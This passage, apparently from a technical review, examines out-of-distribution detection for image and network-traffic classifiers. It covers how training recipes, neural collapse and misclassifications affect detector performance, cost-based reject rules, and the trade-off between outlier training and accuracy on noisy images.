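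When AUROC is first averaged over the detectors, its correlation with accuracy is −0.58 across those 27 networks and 0.76 across the 30 networks up to and including the original. The decline is therefore fairly clear for the average detector, but accuracy is almost no help in predicting how one particular detector will do on one particular kind of input.

Even the decline in the averages depends more on the training recipe than on accuracy, as these six networks show. A1 and A1h are two recipes from the same software library, and TorchVision 2 is a newer recipe that combines many techniques.

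| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

AugMix has higher accuracy and AUROC than the original network. MixUp has almost the same accuracy as AugMix, but its AUROC is more than five points lower. A1 and A1h differ by nine points in AUROC, though their accuracy is practically equal.

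Training longer doesn't have a consistent effect on detection either. With MoCo v3, which learns features without labels, going from 100 to 1,000 epochs raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% and AUROC from 84.1% to 85.6%. With PixMix, which mixes training photographs with patterned pictures, going from 90 to 180 epochs raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered AUROC from 88.1% to 87.3%.

### Why some recipes make detection harder

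MixUp blends two training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another and divides the label between their classes. AugMix mixes altered copies of a single image, so the label stays the same.

Blended labels discourage the high logits that many detectors use to identify familiar images. With an ordinary label, a wider gap between the correct class and the others always lowers the loss. If the label is 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a wider gap increases it.

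Krumpl and colleagues measured the features of four networks. MixUp reduced the features' overall variance, their average length and the number of independent directions in which they varied. CutMix reduced the variance and length slightly further. TorchVision 2, which includes both techniques, reduced both measures much more and increased the share of activations close to zero more than a hundredfold. The range of the largest logit also narrowed, so its values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

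The next table gives FPR95 on wildlife photographs for the largest logit and for ReAct, the method that clips large activations.

| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | FPR95, largest logit (%) | FPR95, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

ReAct has a much lower FPR95 than the largest logit on the original network, but its FPR95 is eleven points higher than the largest logit's on TorchVision 2. The pattern of large activations that ReAct relies on gradually changes under the newer training recipes.

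This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four networks whose recipes differ in several ways. Krumpl and colleagues did not undo the compression in any of these networks to see whether detection recovered. They did test whether badly calibrated confidence could explain the results. Calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right, had a correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC, and most of that correlation came from the adversarially trained networks.

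### Which detectors suffer most

The decline was steepest for ReAct and for SCALE, which multiplies all the features by a factor computed from their values. Both do best, or nearly best, on the original network, probably because their designers developed them on networks like it. GEN, the score based on how spread out the class probabilities are, declined very little. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers with those found in training images, also declined very little. KL matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with typical ones, did not decline at all.

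SCALE nevertheless had the best average rank over the 56 networks, with GRAM second. A detector can perform much worse under some training recipes and still rank first on average, particularly because the collection includes many networks trained much like the original. GRAM is the safer choice for a heavily regularised network, since its average AUROC over all the networks was only 1.7 points below its result on the original.

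Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources, and their results support choosing the detector and the network together. The type of OOD input explained 34% of the variation, the network alone 10%, the detector alone 7%, and the combination of network and detector another 21%. The combination's share rose to about a third when they left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do poorly.

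Most of this evidence comes from a single network design. In a small additional test with four vision transformers, higher accuracy again did not lead to better detection, and methods that edit activations again did much worse than those based on distances or feature statistics.

### Images the classifier gets wrong

A more accurate classifier can improve a detector's AUROC simply because fewer familiar images are misclassified. Because AUROC is an average over pairs of images, an ID accuracy of *a* gives

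AUROC = *a* · AUROC(correct) + (1 − *a*) · AUROC(incorrect)

where the two terms on the right use only the correctly or only the incorrectly labelled familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues report both for three detectors, averaged over the 56 networks and four types of OOD input. The last column is the AUROC for telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, with no OOD images involved.

| Detector | Correct against OOD (%) | Incorrect against OOD (%) | Correct against incorrect (%) |
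|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

If accuracy rises from 55% to 76% and the first two columns stay the same, the AUROC of MSP rises by 0.21 × (90.72 − 67.70), or 4.8 points, even though the score is no better at separating either group from OOD images. The gain is 1.1 points for nearest neighbours and almost zero for GRAM. Part of the positive correlation that earlier studies found with MSP may therefore arise simply because more accurate classifiers put more images in the correctly classified group.

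This effect can't be the whole explanation, because average AUROC varied by 18 points across the adversarially trained networks, far more than the effect could produce. Detection also rose and then fell when Krumpl and colleagues analyzed correct and incorrect predictions separately, and the results for the two groups had a correlation of 0.87. For networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, the AUROCs for correct and incorrect predictions were almost equal, so higher accuracy brings little automatic gain in detection.

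MSP gives misclassified images low scores, which is useful when a system should also reject likely mistakes. But GRAM separates correct classifications from incorrect ones no better than chance.

### Neural collapse

Two equally accurate networks can arrange their features very differently. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe this arrangement using neural collapse, a pattern that often develops late in training. In this pattern, the features of a class's training images gather around one point. The points for different classes spread at equal angles around their common centre, and the final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's point.

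With three classes and two features, complete collapse puts the classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle, in directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the triangle is centred at zero, the final layer has no biases, and the class weights and familiar images' features all have length 1. A familiar image then has a cosine similarity of 1 with its class's weights and a largest logit of 1. An unfamiliar image halfway between two classes is 60 degrees from each, so its largest cosine similarity is 0.5. If its features have length 3, its largest logit is 1.5, so a detector based on logits ranks it as more familiar than the familiar image, while a detector based on cosine similarity ranks the two correctly.

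The experiments broadly fit this picture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13 convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, each trained to classify one of four sets of small photographs. On the VGG-13 networks, which were close to collapse, energy and the largest logit did best on near-OOD images. As the images became less similar to the training data, scores based on angles or on distances to class boundaries became more competitive. The transformers were much further from collapse, and their best scores often measured the error in reconstructing an image's features from a few main directions of the training features.

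To test the connection, they compared pairs of networks to see whether those with similar collapse measurements also had similar detector rankings. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the type of network and training, and between 0.32 and 0.59 after they controlled for performance on ID images. Neural collapse therefore helps to explain why the best detector varies among equally accurate networks, though the correlation doesn't prove that collapse is the cause.

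Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues that controlled how far collapse went during training. Stronger collapse made the networks generalise less well to other distributions but improved detection, even though collapse removes variation that a detector could use. This need not contradict the finding that compressed features are bad for detection. Collapse reduces the variation within classes relative to the distances between them, whereas Krumpl and colleagues measured the total variation, which also falls if the classes move closer together.

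Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used the collapse measurements of the VGG-13 networks to predict good detectors for ResNet-18 networks, without any OOD images for the new networks. Their method recommends about eight of the 22 detectors. The gap in performance between the best recommended detector and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by always using the best single detector.

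More than half of that improvement comes from having eight detectors to choose from. On far-OOD images, for example, the shortfall was 2.57 for the single detector, 1.43 for a random list of the same size and 0.50 for the predicted list. The user would still have to choose from the list. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random list did about as well as the predicted one, so the method isn't yet a reliable way to choose a detector for a large classifier.

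### A test on insects

Saadati, Balu and colleagues (2023) tested the early claim on a more practical task in *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification*. They trained classifiers on photographs of 142 agriculturally important insect species, from a collection of two million images. They produced 15 classifiers of increasing accuracy for each of three network designs, from 80% to 97.5% overall. They then used MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis score to detect photographs of other living things.

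Detection with the energy score improved with accuracy on ResNet-50, but not on VGG11 or RegNetY32. Detection with MSP or the Mahalanobis score improved slightly or not at all. Saadati and colleagues note that ResNet-50 has 23 million parameters and the other two have more than 130 million, and conclude that the correlation disappears in more complex networks. Three designs are too few to establish this, since they differ in much besides size.

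High accuracy also didn't guarantee good detection. The paper's recommended combination, RegNetY32 with energy, had an AUROC of 72%. At the chosen threshold, it accepted 69% of the known insects and 31% of the OOD images.

### Choosing a network and adding a detector

All these studies compare different networks, so they can't measure how adding a detector affects any one network's accuracy. The correlations also don't predict what would happen if someone retrained a network to improve detection, because none of the 56 networks in the ResNet-50 study was trained for that purpose.

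The correlations also depend on which networks the researchers include. Leaving out adversarially trained networks would remove much of the rise, and leaving out networks trained with MixUp, CutMix and similar recipes would remove much of the decline.

The decline matters when choosing a network. Replacing the original ResNet-50 with the TorchVision 2 version raises accuracy by 4.7 points and lowers average AUROC by 14.7 points. A detector that suits the new network may avoid some of that loss. A system with enough compute to run both networks could take its labels from the new one and its detection scores from the original, which would give 80.9% accuracy and an average AUROC of 89.1%.

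## What clean test accuracy leaves out

A detector can reject in-distribution (ID) inputs that the classifier would have labeled correctly, even when separate networks produce the labels and the detection scores. ID accuracy doesn't count these losses. Researchers also usually measure it on clean images, so it can't show whether training for detection has made the classifier worse at handling noise or blur.

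### What refusals do to the answers

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 in-distribution inputs correctly, and a detector rejects 50 of the 1,000. In-distribution accuracy stays at 95%, but the accuracy of the answers users receive depends on which 50 inputs the detector rejects. The last column of the table adds 100 out-of-distribution inputs, of which the detector accepts 33.

| The 50 refused ID inputs | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Accuracy after rejection (%) | The same with 33 OOD inputs accepted (%) |
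|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled correctly | 900 | 50 | 94.7 | 91.6 |
| Unrelated to errors (average) | 902.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 | 91.8 |
| Half of them errors | 925 | 25 | 97.4 | 94.1 |
| All errors | 950 | 0 | 100 | 96.6 |

Without a detector, the system would answer all 1,100 inputs, and 86.4% of its answers would be correct. Every row improves on that percentage, but none has more than 950 correct answers, because refusing an input doesn't correct a wrong label. GRAM, which separated correct from incorrect predictions no better than chance in Krumpl and colleagues' tests, would be close to the second row, and MSP would do better.

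### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Whether it is worth losing 25 correct answers depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that knows these costs. Let a wrong label on an ID input cost 1, refusing an ID input cost *c*_ref, and answering an OOD input cost *c*_out. Correctly refusing an OOD input costs nothing here, although their version allows a cost for that too. If a share π of inputs is OOD, the system should answer *x* when

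(1 − π) *p*_in(*x*) *r*(*x*) + π *p*_out(*x*) *c*_out < (1 − π) *p*_in(*x*) *c*_ref

where *r*(*x*) is the probability that the label is wrong if *x* is in-distribution. The left side is the expected cost of answering and the right side is the expected cost of refusing. Dividing by (1 − π) *p*_in(*x*) gives

*r*(*x*) + *c*_out · [π / (1 − π)] · *p*_out(*x*)/*p*_in(*x*) < *c*_ref

Suppose *c*_ref is 0.2, *c*_out is 1, and there are 100 OOD inputs for every 1,000 ID inputs, so π/(1 − π) is 0.1. An image with a 5% chance of a wrong label and a density ratio of 1 has a score of 0.15, so the system answers. If the ratio is 2, the score is 0.25 and the system refuses. With only one OOD input per 1,000 ID inputs, the second image's score falls to 0.052, so the system answers.

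We can use the same penalties to decide when a detector is worth having. In the example with 1,100 inputs, answering everything gives a total penalty of 150. A detector reduces this to 25 + 33 + 10 = 68 if half of its refusals would have been errors. With only one OOD input instead of 100, answering everything gives a total of 51, and a detector whose refusals are unrelated to errors raises it to about 58. The system would do better without that detector, even though it still catches two thirds of OOD inputs.

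Franc and colleagues' solution uses the classifier that would be best if there were no OOD inputs. The costs affect only which inputs it classifies, so in this ideal case detection need not reduce ID accuracy.

The losses can be hard to put in the same units, so Franc and colleagues also consider limiting how many ID inputs the system refuses and how many OOD inputs it accepts. The best score is still a weighted sum of the error probability and the density ratio. In a synthetic example, the system had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The error probability alone could not meet these limits. Using the density ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted ID inputs, and combining the two lowered it to 13.3%.

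*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the same kind of rule from a limit on the total share of refusals. It also shows that MSP can fail badly. If ten known classes are equally likely for every image, MSP is always 0.1, however likely the image is to belong to an unknown class, so any fixed threshold must accept every image or refuse them all.

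One practical method adds an existing OOD score to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). On ImageNet, with faces as the OOD inputs, the average penalty for mistakes over all refusal rates fell from 0.241 for MSP alone to 0.145 for the combination. With textures, it rose from 0.220 to 0.252. The theory behind the method assumes an accurate density ratio, and a poor substitute for one can make the decisions worse.

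*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two scores separate and accepts an input only if it passes a threshold on each. It measures the result with an F1 score that combines the share of accepted inputs labelled correctly with the share of all ID inputs that receive a correct label. In the example with 925 correct answers, these shares are 94.1% and 92.5%, so F1 is 0.933, compared with 0.905 without a detector.

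This measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, and either threshold can be set to accept everything, so two thresholds can never do worse than one. In practice, an operator has to choose the thresholds in advance. The more informative result is that adding an OOD score helped noticeably with far-OOD inputs but only marginally with near-OOD inputs.

### Refusals in network traffic

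*Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two internet traffic classifiers that use only the size and direction of the first packets in a connection, or flow. One separates malware from benign traffic with 98% accuracy, and the other recognises eight applications with 94% accuracy. When unknown traffic made up roughly a quarter of the flows, their accuracy fell to 73% and 74%, respectively.

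They then tried ODIN and GradBP, both of which leave the classifier unchanged. GradBP measures the size of the gradient an input would produce in a further training step, without taking the step. They also retrained each classifier with an extra class for unknown traffic. The table adds the approximate number of correct labels per 1,000 flows, calculated from their rounded accuracy and refusal rates.

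| Task | Detector | Flows refused (%) | Unknown flows refused (%) | Accuracy after rejection (%) | Correct labels per 1,000 flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | None | 0 | 0 | 73 | 730 |
| Malware | ODIN | 30 | 66 | 87 | 609 |
| Malware | ODIN | 50 | 75 | 87 | 435 |
| Malware | GradBP | 30 | 82 | 93 | 651 |
| Malware | GradBP | 50 | 98 | 99 | 495 |
| Malware | Extra class | 23 | 86 | 94 | 724 |
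| Applications | None | 0 | 0 | 74 | 740 |
| Applications | ODIN | 50 | 92 | 96 | 480 |
| Applications | GradBP | 50 | 84 | 93 | 465 |
| Applications | Extra class | 12 | 54 | 84 | 739 |

GradBP at a 50% refusal rate has the highest accuracy on the malware task, but it gives about 235 fewer correct labels than answering everything. The extra class loses almost none, although it had the advantage of training on unknown traffic from the same source as the test. Raising ODIN's refusal rate from 30% to 50% on the malware task loses another 174 correct labels without improving accuracy.

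In Meiri and colleagues' experiment, GradBP was better with the more accurate classifier and ODIN with the less accurate one. They present this as evidence that the best detector depends on the classifier's accuracy, but the two classifiers also had different tasks and different unknown traffic, so the experiment can't separate these causes. It does show that the choice of detector depends on how many refusals are acceptable, since ODIN and GradBP performed almost identically on both tasks at a 10% refusal rate.

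Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes remain. In one comparison on the malware task, where the unknown traffic was mostly malware, ODIN missed 661 unknown flows, and the classifier labelled 659 of them as benign. Someone using the system to block attacks would consider these errors much more serious than an ordinary wrong label.

### Accuracy on noisy images

Unlike ODIN and GradBP, retraining can change the labels the classifier predicts, and the effect can be much larger on corrupted inputs than on clean ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Best of Both Worlds* by adding mild random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. In the table, the training outliers are downsized ImageNet photographs, and FPR95 is averaged over six OOD sets.

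| Method | Change to the classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| Energy score | None | 96.11 | 87.35 | 32.45 |
| Mahalanobis | None | 96.11 | 87.35 | 32.53 |
| Outlier Exposure | Fine-tuned | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| Energy training | Fine-tuned | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| WOODS | Fine-tuned | 96.01 | 80.14 | 7.12 |
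| SCONE | Fine-tuned | 95.96 | 78.80 | 7.02 |
| POEM | Trained from scratch | 94.32 | 78.89 | 3.32 |
| Prior network | Trained from scratch | 95.69 | 85.52 | 4.28 |
| DUL | Fine-tuned | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |

The network trained with Outlier Exposure correctly labeled only 7 fewer of the 10,000 clean images than the unmodified network, but 1,478 fewer of the noisy ones. Noise also lowered the unmodified network's accuracy by almost nine points, but the drop was much larger after training with outliers.

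SCONE is meant to balance detection with accuracy on shifted images. Its result here may be unfairly low, because it is designed to train on shifted images and Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not give it any.

They also varied the weight on Outlier Exposure's extra loss. As the weight rose from 0 to 0.5, FPR95 fell from 35.2% to 5.6% and the error rate on noisy images rose from 9.6% to 18.5%. This is good evidence that the extra loss caused the additional errors, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain. The error rate rose by nine points here and by fifteen in the main comparison, and the unmodified network's error rate was also lower here (9.6% against 12.7%). With energy training, the smallest weight lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% without raising the error rate.

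### Why sensitivity can conflict with robustness

Zhang, Feng and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicting aims. A detector should be sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, while a robust classifier should stay confident when a familiar object looks different. Training on outliers can make the network less sure about noisy photographs with similar features, just as training on a fox can make it less sure about cats that look like foxes.

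Their theorem puts a lower limit on the cross-entropy loss for shifted images:

loss ≥ *C* − E[√(2(*L*_out − log *K*))] − 2*d*

*L*_out is Outlier Exposure's loss on the OOD test inputs. It reaches its minimum, log *K*, when the network assigns all *K* classes equal probability, so better training on this objective raises the limit. The constant *C* does not depend on the particular trained network. The distance *d* is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks, between how much the two networks disagree on shifted images and how much they disagree on OOD inputs.

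The argument depends on *d* being small. Zhang, Feng and colleagues support this assumption with examples of OOD images that closely resemble shifted ones, but they do not measure *d*. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, the constant in their proof is at most 0.8, so the limit is negative whenever *d* is above 0.4. Cross-entropy is never negative, so a negative limit adds no information. Flexible networks could easily have a larger *d*, because two of them can agree on one group of images and disagree on another.

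The theorem also concerns confidence, not accuracy. Even at its highest value, 0.8, the lower limit on loss allows a network to give the correct class a 44% probability on every noisy image and each of the other classes about 6%. That network would have a loss of 0.82 and still label every noisy image correctly. The evidence that accuracy falls comes from the experiments.

Energy training tends to even out the logits on an outlier because its gradient is largest for the classes with the highest logits, although it does not explicitly require equal probabilities. On shifted images, it raised the average entropy of the CIFAR-10 network's predictions from 0.11 to 1.05 when the outliers came from ImageNet, but only to 0.14 when they came from TIN-597, a smaller collection. Noisy accuracy also fell less with TIN-597, by 3.7 points instead of 8.3. This fits the explanation, and it means that the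 choice of outliers can matter as much as the choice of loss.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) changes the network's uncertainty about an outlier without changing the class probabilities it predicts. The network outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The outputs (21, 6, 3) and (7, 2, 1) both give average probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the second distribution is more spread out. A detector can use the spread as its score while the classifier uses the averages.

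DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with the usual loss on ID images. For each outlier it adds, in the simplest case,

λ · max(0, *h*₀ + *m* − *h*) + γ · KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

Here *h*₀ and *h* measure the spread before and after fine-tuning, and *m* is the target increase. The second term is the divergence between the new class probabilities *p* and the original ones *p*₀, and it is zero when the two are the same.

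This is closely related to energy training. If each α is the exponential of a logit, dividing every α by 3 subtracts log 3 from every logit, which raises the energy without changing the class probabilities.

Tests on CIFAR-10 support the explanation better than the theorem does. DUL had a noisy accuracy of 88.0%, about the same as the original network, and an FPR95 of 5.9%. Adding only the divergence term to energy training raised noisy accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5%, but clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points and FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to Outlier Exposure restored noisy accuracy to 87.4% but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%, because Outlier Exposure pushes the probabilities to be equal while the divergence term keeps them as they were.

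Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe DUL as free of the usual trade-off. That is fair for accuracy, but three other methods in the CIFAR-10 comparison had a lower FPR95. DUL also retrains the classifier, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular input will keep its predicted label.

The damage from outlier training varies with the kind of corruption. Averaged over 15 kinds applied to CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure raised the error rate from 23.6% to 32.4%, while DUL left it at 23.7%. Outlier Exposure raised the error rate from 42.4% to 82.0% on images blurred as if through frosted glass, but lowered it from 18.2% to 17.0% on images with altered contrast.

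On ImageNet-200, the problem almost disappeared. Outlier Exposure and the ordinary network both had a noisy accuracy of 74.8%. But the training also had little effect on detection, with an FPR95 of 53.6% against 51.9% for the energy score of the unmodified network. The result therefore doesn't show that larger images remove the conflict.

Li and colleagues' experiment with Outlier Exposure on a smaller network supports the same conclusion. They add that convolutional layers and data augmentation are meant to keep predictions the same when an image shifts or changes slightly, so using those predictions to detect such changes conflicts with the classifier's design.

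Activation editing seems much safer for accuracy on corrupted images. Guglielmo and Masana applied several edits to a CIFAR-10 network and found that accuracy, averaged over the types of corruption, stayed close to the unmodified network's. However, one variant of their own method raised accuracy on low-contrast images and lowered it on some other types.

### Should a detector refuse shifted images?

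Full-spectrum benchmarks count all noisy images and other covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, while other benchmarks count them all as OOD. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) argue that a detector should instead accept an input if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, whatever caused the error.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 700 of 1,000 blurred photographs. If blurred images count as OOD, a detector that rejects all of them gets a perfect score, even though it discards 700 correct answers. If they count as in-distribution, the perfect score goes to a detector that accepts all of them, including the 300 errors. Under Averly and Chao's definition, both detectors make mistakes, and the best detector accepts exactly the 700 photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

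One study sets the threshold to accept 95% of the ID images that the classifier labels correctly, instead of 95% of all ID images. Misclassified images usually have lower scores, so this threshold is stricter and catches more OOD inputs for the same loss of correct answers. In the study's tests on ImageNet classifiers, MSP was often better than newer scores at finding misclassified images, both ordinary and shifted. A different score was often best for finding images of unknown classes, which is another reason to use two scores.

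Averly and Chao also report that errors on shifted images are easier to detect when the classifier is more robust. But their F1 score for shifted images rises with accuracy even if the detector accepts every image. For example, if the detector accepts all 1,000 blurred photographs in a test set, F1 is 0.82 when the classifier labels 700 correctly and 0.67 when it labels 500 correctly.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) designs its score similarly, comparing how likely an input is among those the classifier gets right with how likely it is among those the classifier gets wrong. This doesn't require knowing whether an error comes from noise or from a new class.

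*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some changes leave an image without enough information for the task, even though its true class is one of the classifier's classes. The system should then discard the prediction as unreliable. A classifier that guesses among ten classes would still be right about one time in ten, and Averly and Chao's definition would count refusing those correct guesses as a mistake. The cost-based rule avoids this problem because it uses the probability of an error, not whether the prediction turned out to be right. With a refusal cost of 0.2, it would refuse every image on which the classifier could only guess.
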